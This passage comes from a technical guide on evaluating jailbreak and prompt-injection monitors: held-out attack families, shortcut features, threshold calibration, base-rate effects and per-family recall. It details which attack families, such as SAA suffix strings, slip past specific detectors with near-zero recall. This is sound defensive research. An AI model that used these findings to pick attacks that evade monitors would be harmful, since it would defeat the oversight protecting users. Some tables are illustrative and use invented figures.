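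Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients in each probe, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have looked like sensible signs of an attack to anyone who didn't hold out datasets.

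A feature that correctly detects a technique can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains that technique, the feature will lose most of its coefficient when that dataset is removed. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but someone still has to judge whether the feature has anything to do with harm.

The evidence that shortcuts cause the fall in AUC is weaker than the evidence that they exist. When Fomin removed all the identified shortcut features from the Llama probe, its average AUC on held-out datasets containing both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features had been causing the fall, removing them should have raised the AUC. Fomin attributes the result to other features that carry much of the same information and take their place. This is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show how much of the fall comes from shortcuts.

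Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, most of them methods for making a classifier work on unfamiliar sources:

- training the probe against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset
- giving small datasets more weight, by two different formulas
- balancing the categories of attack
- balancing harmful and harmless examples
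- setting the shortcut features to zero, which Fomin tried on Gemma

None of these methods came close to eliminating the gap. They changed overall held-out accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Fomin tuned them only to a reasonable extent, so a better version of one of them might do more.

Removing the 16 directions was the most informative failure. It raised accuracy on one dataset of injected emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, and accuracy fell overall. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, so a team can't simply remove them without hurting detection.

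### Holding out a whole category

When Fomin held out one dataset, others with the same kind of attack usually stayed in the training data. In another test, Fomin removed every dataset in a category at once.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injected instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
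| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The drop for harmful requests is by far the largest. That category has two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations. When only one was held out, the probe could still train on the other, so the 71.1% figure is weak evidence of how the probe would handle a kind of harmful request it had never seen.

Holding out more data sometimes helped. The probe's score on LLMail, a dataset of injected emails, rose by 9.9 points when training excluded the other two injection datasets as well as LLMail. Fomin suggests that the probe had learned misleading signs of an injection from those two datasets. The averages for injected instructions are nearly identical because changes on individual datasets went in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out.

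Holding out a dataset shows how well a monitor handles text from a new collection, including its formatting, its topics and the habits of the people who wrote it. It can't show how well the monitor handles a new technique, because the training datasets may contain the same one. Holding out a category comes closer to testing this, but each category has its own datasets, so this removes both the technique and its sources from training, and a poor result could come from either.

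Results can also differ more within a category than between categories. When single datasets were held out, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both contain plain harmful requests.

### Changing the attack and keeping the text

One way to separate technique from source is to insert different attacks into the same kind of text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) did this in *Get my drift?* to test TaskTracker, a probe for prompt injection. TaskTracker compares a language model's activations before and after the model reads a document. If the document contains an instruction that the model takes as a new task, the activations should shift in a recognisable way.

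The training data paired users' questions with passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Half of the passages were clean, and the other half had an ordinary instruction inserted, such as a trivia question. The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks and malicious instructions out of training, then tested the probe on passages with jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks inserted. Because clean and attacked examples used the same kind of passage, the probe could not separate them by the passage's source.

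Only some of the test passages came from a familiar source, a separate portion of SQuAD. The rest came from HotPotQA, whose examples typically have several paragraphs. The researchers added these to rule out a shortcut based on length, since inserting an instruction makes a passage longer. On this test, the probe for the language model Phi-3 14B had an AUC of 0.996.

That is good evidence that a probe trained on harmless inserted instructions can detect malicious ones, but weaker evidence that it can do so in documents unlike encyclopedia passages. On a private collection that included very long documents, code, several languages and more subtly worded injections, the same probe's AUC was 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. The private collection differed in both its documents and its attacks, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

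Even a carefully held-out test can share a shortcut with the training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes on agents in four simulated applications, including a bank and a travel service. They trained on two applications and tested on the other two. For comparison, they built a classifier whose only inputs were seven numbers describing how far the conversation had progressed and how long the texts were. It had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 in the unfamiliar applications.

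It did so well because the benchmark places its injections at predictable points in a conversation, and the injections usually make the text longer. This was true in all four applications, so holding out two of them did not remove the shortcut.

To expose it, the researchers compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In applications seen during training, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the notices across six language models. Adding such pairs to the training data cut these figures to 17% and 11%, while the probes still caught 96% of attacks written as plain text. False alarms also stayed low in unfamiliar applications, but there the retrained probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the same threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

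Any team can easily copy the seven-number classifier as a check. If length, position or the name of the source predicts the label almost as well as the monitor does, a high score on the held-out family is not evidence that the monitor detects attacks. The team then needs harmless examples that match the attacks on those features.

### Errors that spoil the test

The most common temptation is to tune on the held-out family, for instance by running the full test with ten settings and reporting the one with the best average. This can inflate the score substantially. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains from special training methods on one image benchmark vanished when the test data wasn't used to choose settings.

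Fomin's study has a mild form of this problem. For each language model, Fomin selected the layer and text position by accuracy on the held-out datasets. On Llama, that accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations tried, and the main results use one of the two best. An inner leave-one-out test might have picked a worse combination, so the held-out AUC of 0.912 is probably a little too high, which would make the real gap larger.

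Holding out several groups limits the damage, because it is harder to find one setting that suits them all. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends multiple test groups for this reason. Changing the plan after seeing the results causes a similar leak. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), the held-out source supplies no data for training, calibration or validation, but the researchers still call one evaluation exploratory because they designed its split after seeing earlier results.

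A held-out attack family can also influence the monitor through the underlying language model. AdvBench dates from 2023 and Llama-3.1 from 2024, so Llama's training data may have included AdvBench prompts, and its developers may have trained it to refuse similar requests. Its activations could then already separate those prompts from harmless ones, and leaving AdvBench out of the probe's training data wouldn't change that. The best protection is to test on some attacks that became public after the language model's training ended, or that were never public.

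Bought-in monitors are even harder to test, since the buyer may not know what data they were trained on. Fomin ran Meta's PromptGuard 2 on the same benchmark, and it caught every attack in Mosscap but only 37% of injected instructions. Without its training data, nobody can tell whether either kind of attack was new to it. A team that builds its own monitor from several trained parts has more control, but it must retrain all of them for each held-out family. For example, the system-prompt leakage detector contains a text classifier and another classifier that looks for patterns across queries. If the team held a family out of only one classifier's training data, the other would still have trained on it.

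Pooling scores from different monitors distorts AUC. Suppose one monitor gives two attacks scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and two harmless prompts 0.1 and 0.2. Another monitor gives its attacks 0.8 and 0.9 and its harmless prompts 0.5 and 0.6. Each monitor scores its attacks above its harmless prompts, so each has an AUC of 1. If the team puts all eight scores in one list, the attack has the higher score in only 12 of the 16 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, and the AUC is 0.75.

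Changes in the mix of training data make such differences likely. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed this with random data, on which a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. When they held out one example at a time and pooled the scores, a standard classifier's AUC averaged 0.23. Each time they held out a positive example, the training set had one fewer positive, so the classifier gave slightly lower scores. Also removing an example of the opposite class from the training set restored the AUC to 0.5.

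Holding out an attack family shifts the class ratio much more. If the team has 500 attacks, 200 of them role-play, and 5,000 harmless prompts, attacks make up 9.1% of the training data with every family present and 5.7% without role-play. The team can keep the ratio constant by training on only 3,000 harmless prompts when role-play is held out, or it can give the two classes equal total weight. It should also calculate AUC separately for each held-out family where possible. A test set with only one class has no AUC, and averages of separate AUCs are noisy when the sets are small (*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, 2018).

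Fomin had to pool because 11 of the 17 groups contained only one class. The probes gave equal weight to attacks and harmless prompts, which should remove most of the bias that Austin and colleagues found, but different probes' scores could still differ in scale. Comparing results on individual datasets therefore gives better evidence of a gap than the fall from 0.996 to 0.912. On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, the gap between the two tests averaged 12.5 points, so pooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

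Finally, a held-out family may have too few examples. If a monitor catches 60% of 75 persuasion attacks, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. With 20 attacks, it would be about 21. Near-copies among the attacks make the true margin wider. In Fomin's comparison, the 2.5-point gap for Deepset relies on a familiar test set of only 116 prompts. That set alone has a margin of about 7 points, so the true gap could be zero or several times larger. Adding harmless prompts doesn't make up for having too few attacks. The unfamiliar test data in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* contains 10,327 harmless prompts but only 376 attacks, so it gives a precise false-positive rate but a much rougher estimate of recall, especially for any one type of attack. Repeating each test with new random seeds, as *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* does five times, measures how much the result depends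 on chance in training, but it adds no attacks to the test.

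## Setting the alarm threshold and reading results family by family

Recall on a held-out family depends on the threshold, so recall figures are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Developers usually decide how many false alarms are tolerable, then find the threshold that produces that many.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Suppose that the team will accept a false-positive rate of α. It scores a set C of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at

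t = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

Here s(x) is the monitor's score for prompt x, and Q₁₋α is the score at or below which a fraction 1 − α of the prompts fall. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the team sets the threshold so that 99% of the harmless prompts score at or below it. The calculation uses no attacks, so it works the same way whichever attack family the team holds out.

The formula gives the chosen rate only on prompts like those in C, so C should come from the traffic the monitor will screen. Rates can differ widely even within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

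Live traffic contains some attacks, but usually too few to distort the threshold. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 contains about one, while a 1% threshold flags 100. Sample size is a bigger concern. With 200 harmless prompts, only two score above a 1% threshold, and the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.3% to 3.6%. With 10,000 prompts, that range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

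The team should then measure the actual flag rate on fresh traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but one was almost twice the other, even though the systems were meant to be equally strict. The researchers ran their final system in a month-long shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic without acting on it.

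Some teams weigh the two kinds of error instead of fixing a budget. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate. If harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, this weighting still makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms (9,999 / 10). At that threshold, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

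A language model that judges prompts with a yes or no has no score to put a threshold on, but changing the wording of its instructions has a similar effect to moving a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares four wordings. Recall on injected instructions ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

Each monitor in a leave-one-family-out test needs its own threshold. In *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own company's detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) trained the detector five times on different parts of the same data, and the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. But once a monitor has a threshold, the team should use it on every test set. Goehausen and Sousa criticise evaluations that tune a separate threshold for each dataset. A deployed monitor couldn't switch between thresholds, because prompts arrive without labels for their dataset or attack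 family.

### What a false-positive rate means when attacks are rare

Suppose that a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. With 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 60 attacks and 9,999 harmless conversations. Only about 0.6% of its alarms are real. This share is the monitor's precision, and it depends on the share of traffic that is attacks (π), the recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F):

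precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 1.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 1.2%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance.

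Test sets can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. If half the conversations were attacks, the same monitor would have a precision of 98%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that read AI agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

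One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those that resembled attacks, so its precision at that 2% rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless sessions.

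The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Ten thousand per million conversations would be far too many if each one blocked a user, but not if each one sent the conversation to a second classifier. In the final cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe passed about 55,000 of every million conversations (5.5%) to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 500 (0.05%).

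### When a threshold comes from the wrong prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts still work on prompts from real users. They ran four detectors on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against their twelve attack families. All four detectors read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, at each layer of the model, and flags unusual patterns.
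- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The last is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts.

As a baseline, they also measured perplexity, which is how improbable the text looks to a language model.

The researchers first set each threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, MTK's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% on Llama-3 to 27.2% on Mistral. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity baseline also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three. With so few calibration prompts, chance could push a rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations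 of detector and model exceeded 5%.

The Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so the thresholds were too low. For MTK and the probe, one likely reason for the lower scores is that their harmless reference examples included other Dolly prompts. Setting the threshold on prompts from a familiar source has the same weakness as testing on such prompts.

When the researchers set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But average recall fell sharply, because much of the earlier recall had come from flagging far more prompts than intended. MTK's recall on Llama-2 dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the probe's recall on Vicuna dropped from 76.5% to 40.3%.

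### How a high AUC can hide a near-total miss

These are MTK's results with thresholds set on ToxicChat:

| Chat model | Mean AUC | Mean recall at 5% | Mean recall at 1% | Worst family at 5% | Its AUC | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | Zulu translation | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
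| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% |

SAA is a family of attacks that put a harmful request in a template and add a string of characters at the end. On Llama-3, MTK ranked an SAA attack above a harmless prompt 91.8% of the time, but caught only one attack in 500.

Both figures can be true because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUC is 0.92, but the monitor catches none of the attacks at any false-positive rate below 8%. Something similar happened on Llama-2, where MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

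The original SAA file contained a single request, but MTK on Llama-3 also missed nearly all of the rebuilt set of 850 requests, catching only 0.7%. When the researchers removed the string of characters, it caught 96.9%. The string therefore hid requests that MTK could otherwise detect in that template.

Low recall can come from two kinds of failure. In a ranking failure, the monitor doesn't score the attacks above harmless prompts, so no threshold works well. For example, HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUC of only 0.090 for SAA. In a threshold failure, as happened with MTK, the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but not higher than the few that determine the threshold.

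The two failures need different remedies. A team might fix a threshold failure by accepting somewhat more false alarms, especially if a second classifier reviews them. A ranking failure needs different training data or a different signal. Perplexity, for example, caught every SAA attack on three of the four models at the 1% setting, because the strings are so improbable. But it caught an average of only 8.5% to 17.1% of attacks across the twelve families, many of which use fluent text.

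Near-total misses like MTK's were common. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chat model, at least one sizeable family had an AUC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20% at the 5% setting. At 1%, the best average recall of any internal detector was 41.6%. A drop in AUC, such as the one from 0.996 to 0.912 in *When Benchmarks Lie*, therefore doesn't show how much recall a monitor loses at the threshold it will use.

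### Why attack families compete

When a team fixes the false-positive rate, training on one attack family can lower recall on another, because all the families share one threshold. Suppose a team allows 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts, which sets the threshold at 0.80, and the monitor catches 60% of persuasion attacks. The team then adds encoded attacks to the training data. After retraining, the monitor gives high scores to text that looks like code, including 70 harmless prompts that used to score below 0.80. Now 170 harmless prompts score above 0.80, so the team has to raise the threshold to 0.87 to get back to 100. If 15% of persuasion attacks score between 0.80 and 0.87, recall on persuasion falls from 60% to 45%, even though the monitor scores those attacks the same as before.

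The team may be able to avoid this competition by also training on harmless code. If the monitor learns to tell that code from encoded attacks, the threshold can stay where it was. Adding a family can also make the monitor better or worse at scoring the other families.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of adding one family to MTK's reference set. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA attacks that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. After each change, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold for 5% false positives. The results are averages over three reference sets:

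| Chat model | SAA recall, control | SAA recall, SAA added | Mean of other 11 families, control | Mean of other 11 families, SAA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the added examples raised SAA recall by about 99 points and lowered recall on the other eleven families by six or seven points on average, or about 70 points in total. That would be a net gain if real attacks were spread evenly over the twelve families, but might not be if SAA attacks were rare. On Llama-2, SAA recall also rose a lot, and the other families lost no recall compared with the control.

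On Mistral, SAA recall fell slightly after the change, and average recall for the other families dropped sharply to 9.5%. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a difference that existed before the change may be relevant. MTK flags prompts whose pattern of similarity to the reference prompts is unusual in either direction. SAA attacks originally stood out on the other three models because unusually few harmful reference prompts were close to them, while on Mistral unusually many were. Adding SAA attacks to the reference set could therefore easily have a different effect on Mistral.

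A classifier trained on labelled attacks works differently from MTK, so these trade-offs may differ in size. A team should still reset the threshold after adding a family and remeasure recall on every other family.

Even random changes to the reference examples affected the results. When the researchers redrew Mistral's reference set at random and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA recall ranged from 0% to 100%. The released version of MTK uses one random draw for each model. Out of about 50 draws, the released one had the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. A team that reports one draw should at least show how the others performed.

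### Confident misses

A missed attack is less worrying if its score is close to the threshold, because a second check could focus on inputs that score in that range. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether the attacks that prompt-injection detectors miss do score close to the threshold. He used ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which all give a probability that the input is an attack. He set each detector's threshold for 1% false positives on harmless standalone prompts and left it unchanged for other kinds of input, including jailbreaks and documents with hidden instructions.

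The share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%. To measure how confident they were when they missed, Biswas used a severity score:

S = (1 / |M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Here M is the set of missed attacks, |M| is their number, and pᵢ is the probability of attack that the detector gave to attack i. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, which means the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of attack close to zero.

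That result follows partly from the low thresholds, as Biswas points out. They ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, and a missed attack has to score below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. The missed attacks' average scores, 0.001 to 0.007, are better evidence because they were two to thirty times lower than the threshold. A cascade that sends only middling scores to a second check would let these attacks through.

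Calibration error, the usual test of whether a detector's probabilities are trustworthy, can miss this problem. It measures the average gap between the detector's probabilities and the actual shares of attacks. If a detector is well calibrated, then, for example, 10% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.1 are attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard on documents with hidden scams or misinformation, the error was a low 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

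The low figure means little because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks. A detector that gave every document a probability of zero would have an error of only 0.072 (60 / 838). The high figure is also hard to interpret. On attacks alone, the error is the average distance of the scores from 1, and even a well-calibrated detector would give low scores to attacks that look harmless. With a threshold of only 0.004, this detector still caught 78% of the attacks, but it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

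Biswas found both kinds of failure on instructions that change the form of the model's output, such as an order to reply in code. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42 on these attacks, which is worse than chance. When he reset its threshold for 1% false positives on the harmless documents, it missed 99% of the attacks. A language model used as a judge had an AUC of 0.91 but missed 80.5% of the attacks at its original threshold, which flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and so could have been lowered. Biswas attributes the judge's misses entirely to the threshold. He may be right, but the SAA results show that an AUC of 0.91 doesn't guarantee good recall at a 1% false positive rate.

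Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two small language models, where the instructions worked 41% and 43% of the time. The ones that a detector missed worked about as often as the ones it caught, so the missed attacks were not just ones that would have failed anyway.

### A report for each family

A useful report gives the realised false-positive rate and the recall for each family at a 1% setting, with intervals, and names the worst family. Suppose that the team with four families sets each monitor's threshold on 10,000 harmless conversations from its own traffic and measures the false-positive rate on 10,000 later ones. With invented results, its report might look like this:

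| Held-out family | Attacks | Realised false-positive rate | Recall (95% interval) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 175 | 1.0% | 80% (73–85%) | 0.97 |
| Persuasion | 75 | 0.9% | 60% (49–70%) | 0.94 |
| Obfuscation | 150 | 1.3% | 42% (34–50%) | 0.74 |
| Prompt injection (worst) | 75 | 1.1% | 8% (4–16%) | 0.91 |

Prompt injection has a high AUC, so the team should check its recall at false-positive rates of 2% and 5% before collecting new data. Obfuscation looks more like a ranking failure. Its recall is also slightly inflated by a false-positive rate of 1.3%, so the team should adjust that threshold before comparing obfuscation with the other families. The role-play row leaves out the 25 screenplays that also use persuasion.

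The report should also state where the harmless prompts came from and give the false-positive rate for each main type, such as coding, chemistry and ordinary chat. A single rate can hide a group of users whose harmless requests the monitor flags constantly.

The intervals in the table are calculated as if every attack were independent and the threshold were fixed. If many attacks share a request, the team can get a more accurate interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the requests at random thousands of times and recalculating recall each time. Each time, it should also redraw the harmless prompts and reset the threshold. Otherwise the interval would leave out uncertainty in the threshold, which can have a large effect. For SAA on Llama-2, a small change in the threshold moved recall from 11% to 100%.

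Recall in such a report measures how many attack prompts the monitor catches, not how much harm it prevents. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of giving someone usable help. A team that can read some of the responses should therefore report separately how many missed attacks produced a response that an attacker could use.

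## Choosing between more attack families and more examples of each

A family-by-family report shows which attacks a monitor misses, but not what data to collect next. Someone has to find or write every labelled attack and check it, so a team with a fixed budget can only add families by collecting fewer examples of each.

Suppose a team can collect 6,000 labelled attacks. A deep training set has 1,000 examples from each of six common families, while a broad one has 250 examples from each of 24 families, including the same six. The team adds the same harmless prompts to both sets, trains one monitor on each, and sets each monitor's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%.

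### What each kind of data can teach

Training on more attack families can push a classifier towards features that attacks have in common. If every attack in the training data is a role-play, a phrase such as "stay in character" may predict the label as well as signs of a harmful request do. If the attacks come equally from 24 families, that phrase marks only about 4% of them, while signs of a harmful request appear in most. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and using one feature for all 24 families is simpler than using a different feature for each. An attack from a new family probably won't contain the old phrases, but it will still contain a harmful request in some form.

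The classifier may not learn the shared feature, though. A large model can easily memorise 24 signatures, and it probably will if they are easier to detect than harm and never appear in harmless prompts. If only attacks use Base64, for example, the classifier can flag all Base64. Adding attacks in Morse code then teaches it to flag Morse code, which doesn't help it catch a persuasive letter. Reliance on such signatures may explain why the detectors that Waibl and colleagues tested so often flagged disguised harmless requests. As with other shortcuts, the remedy is to add harmless examples with the same signatures, such as a recipe in Base64 or a role-play about a detective.

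More examples of each attack family help most near the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold depends on the few harmless prompts that look most like attacks, such as a novelist's request for a scene in which a chemist explains her work. To catch a real attack written in that style, the monitor has to score it above the novelist's prompt. If 2% of role-play attacks are this subtle, the deep plan includes about 20 of them and the broad plan about five. Most role-play attacks are more obvious and score high under either plan, so the broad plan might have nearly the same AUC but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

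Extra examples add depth only if they differ from each other. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to answer harmful requests safely, using a different set of 3,000 requests each time. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across seven test sets when the training requests had varied wording. The average was 19% when they simplified the vocabulary or picked training requests that resembled each other.

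### When the broad plan is better

Assume that the two monitors miss these shares of attacks. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Common attacks missed | New attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep (6 families, 1,000 examples each) | 11% | 60% |
| Broad (24 families, 250 examples each) | 22% | 40% |

Common attacks come from the six families in both plans, and new attacks come from families in neither. For now, assume that nobody uses the other 18 families. If a share q of real attacks is new, the plans miss

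deep: 0.11(1 − q) + 0.60q

broad: 0.22(1 − q) + 0.40q

When 10% of attacks are new, the deep plan misses 15.9% of all attacks and the broad plan 23.8%. When half are new, the figures are 35.5% and 31%. The plans are equal at

q* = c / (c + g) = 11 / (11 + 20) ≈ 35%

Here c is how many percentage points worse the broad plan does on common attacks, and g is how many percentage points better it does on new ones. The broad plan is better only if more than about 35% of attacks are new.

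That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, which the table changes one at a time. Where the number of examples changes, the calculation is based on the assumption that a quarter as many examples leads to twice the misses on common attacks, as with the 11% and 22%.

| Change | c | g | Broad plan is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 20 | 35% |
| Extra examples add little, so the broad plan misses only 14% of common attacks | 3 | 20 | 13% |
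| The added families resemble the old ones, so the broad plan misses 55% of new attacks | 11 | 5 | 69% |
| The budget is four times larger | 5.5 | 20 | 22% |
| Finding a family costs as much as labelling 100 examples | 16.8 | 20 | 46% |
| A missed new attack does twice the damage of a missed common one | 11 | 40 | 22% |

The 18 other families can also affect which plan is better. Suppose 10% of real attacks come from them, and the broad plan misses 25% of these while the deep plan misses 60%, its miss rate for any unfamiliar attack. The broad plan is then better when more than about 21% of attacks are new.

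A team can also choose a middle plan, such as 12 families with 500 examples of each. By the same pattern, this plan would miss about 16% of common attacks. If each doubling of the number of families cuts the misses on new attacks by the same proportion, it would miss 49% of new ones. It is the best of the three plans when between 29% and 42% of attacks are new. But when 35% are new, all three plans miss 27% or 28% of attacks, so a team near the break-even point has little to gain from a more exact answer.

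The share of attacks that are new is the hardest input to measure, because a team can't count the attacks it missed. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something to their taxonomy, but this is a rough guide at best because it counts attacks in research papers. Real traffic probably contains many copies of a few popular jailbreaks, which would make the share of new attacks lower. On the other hand, the attackers with the most dangerous aims may be the most willing to invent new attacks.

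The miss rates are easier to estimate. A team can hold out a few attack families and train small monitors on the rest, varying the number of families and the number of examples separately. If recall on familiar families stops rising at 300 examples each, the team can spend the rest of the budget on adding families and lose almost no recall on the familiar ones.

### Studies of variety against volume

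Four recent studies compare different mixes of training attacks. All four train or adjust the chat model itself to refuse, and none trains a separate monitor. They measure how often an attack gets a harmful answer or how often the model rejects it.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that adding more training examples lowered the attack success rate more than adding attack styles or harmful topics. They trained two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two answers to each request and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred answer was safe, and the other was an unsafe answer from the model itself. The researchers varied the number of attack styles in the training data from 1 to 12 and the number of harmful topics from 1 to 6, then tested the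 models on other styles and topics. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 examples.

However, many of the styles are similar. The training list includes three kinds of special instruction, two kinds of distraction and two versions of ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a request and nests it inside another task. Grouping similar styles would reduce the training list to about seven families. Seven of the nine test styles are variants from one generator, and another is a third version of ReNeLLM. The experiment therefore varied breadth less than it appears to, and tested the models on only two or three distinct kinds of attack.

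*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from variety. The researchers left a chat model's weights unchanged and learned to strengthen or weaken the output of some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. They used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples, and tested five models on nine types of attack.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless lookalikes refused |
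|---|---|---|
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| 15 with GCG strings | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| 5 of each | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Without the defence, the models rejected about 71% of attacks on average. Fifteen harmful requests without jailbreaks raised that to 96.4%, almost the same as the mix of three attack families. Human-written jailbreaks alone did better than the mix. Quadrupling the mixed training set raised the rejection rate to 99.05%, so here too adding examples helped more than adding attack families.

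With so few examples, the choice of examples may matter more than the number of families. After training on the mix, which included five human-written jailbreaks, the DeepSeek model rejected 72.8% of other human-written jailbreaks. It rejected 93.2% after training on plain requests alone. The five relevant examples are unlikely to have made the model worse in general, so part of the gap may come from which 15 examples the researchers happened to use.

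Wu and colleagues found a large benefit from variety. They took one set of harmful requests and disguised it in three ways: by putting every request in the past tense, by applying ReNeLLM to every request, or by using a mix of six methods that included both. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version. These are the attack success rates:

| Test set | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
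|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, rewritten in the past tense | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, rewritten with personas | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 28% | 24% | 19% |
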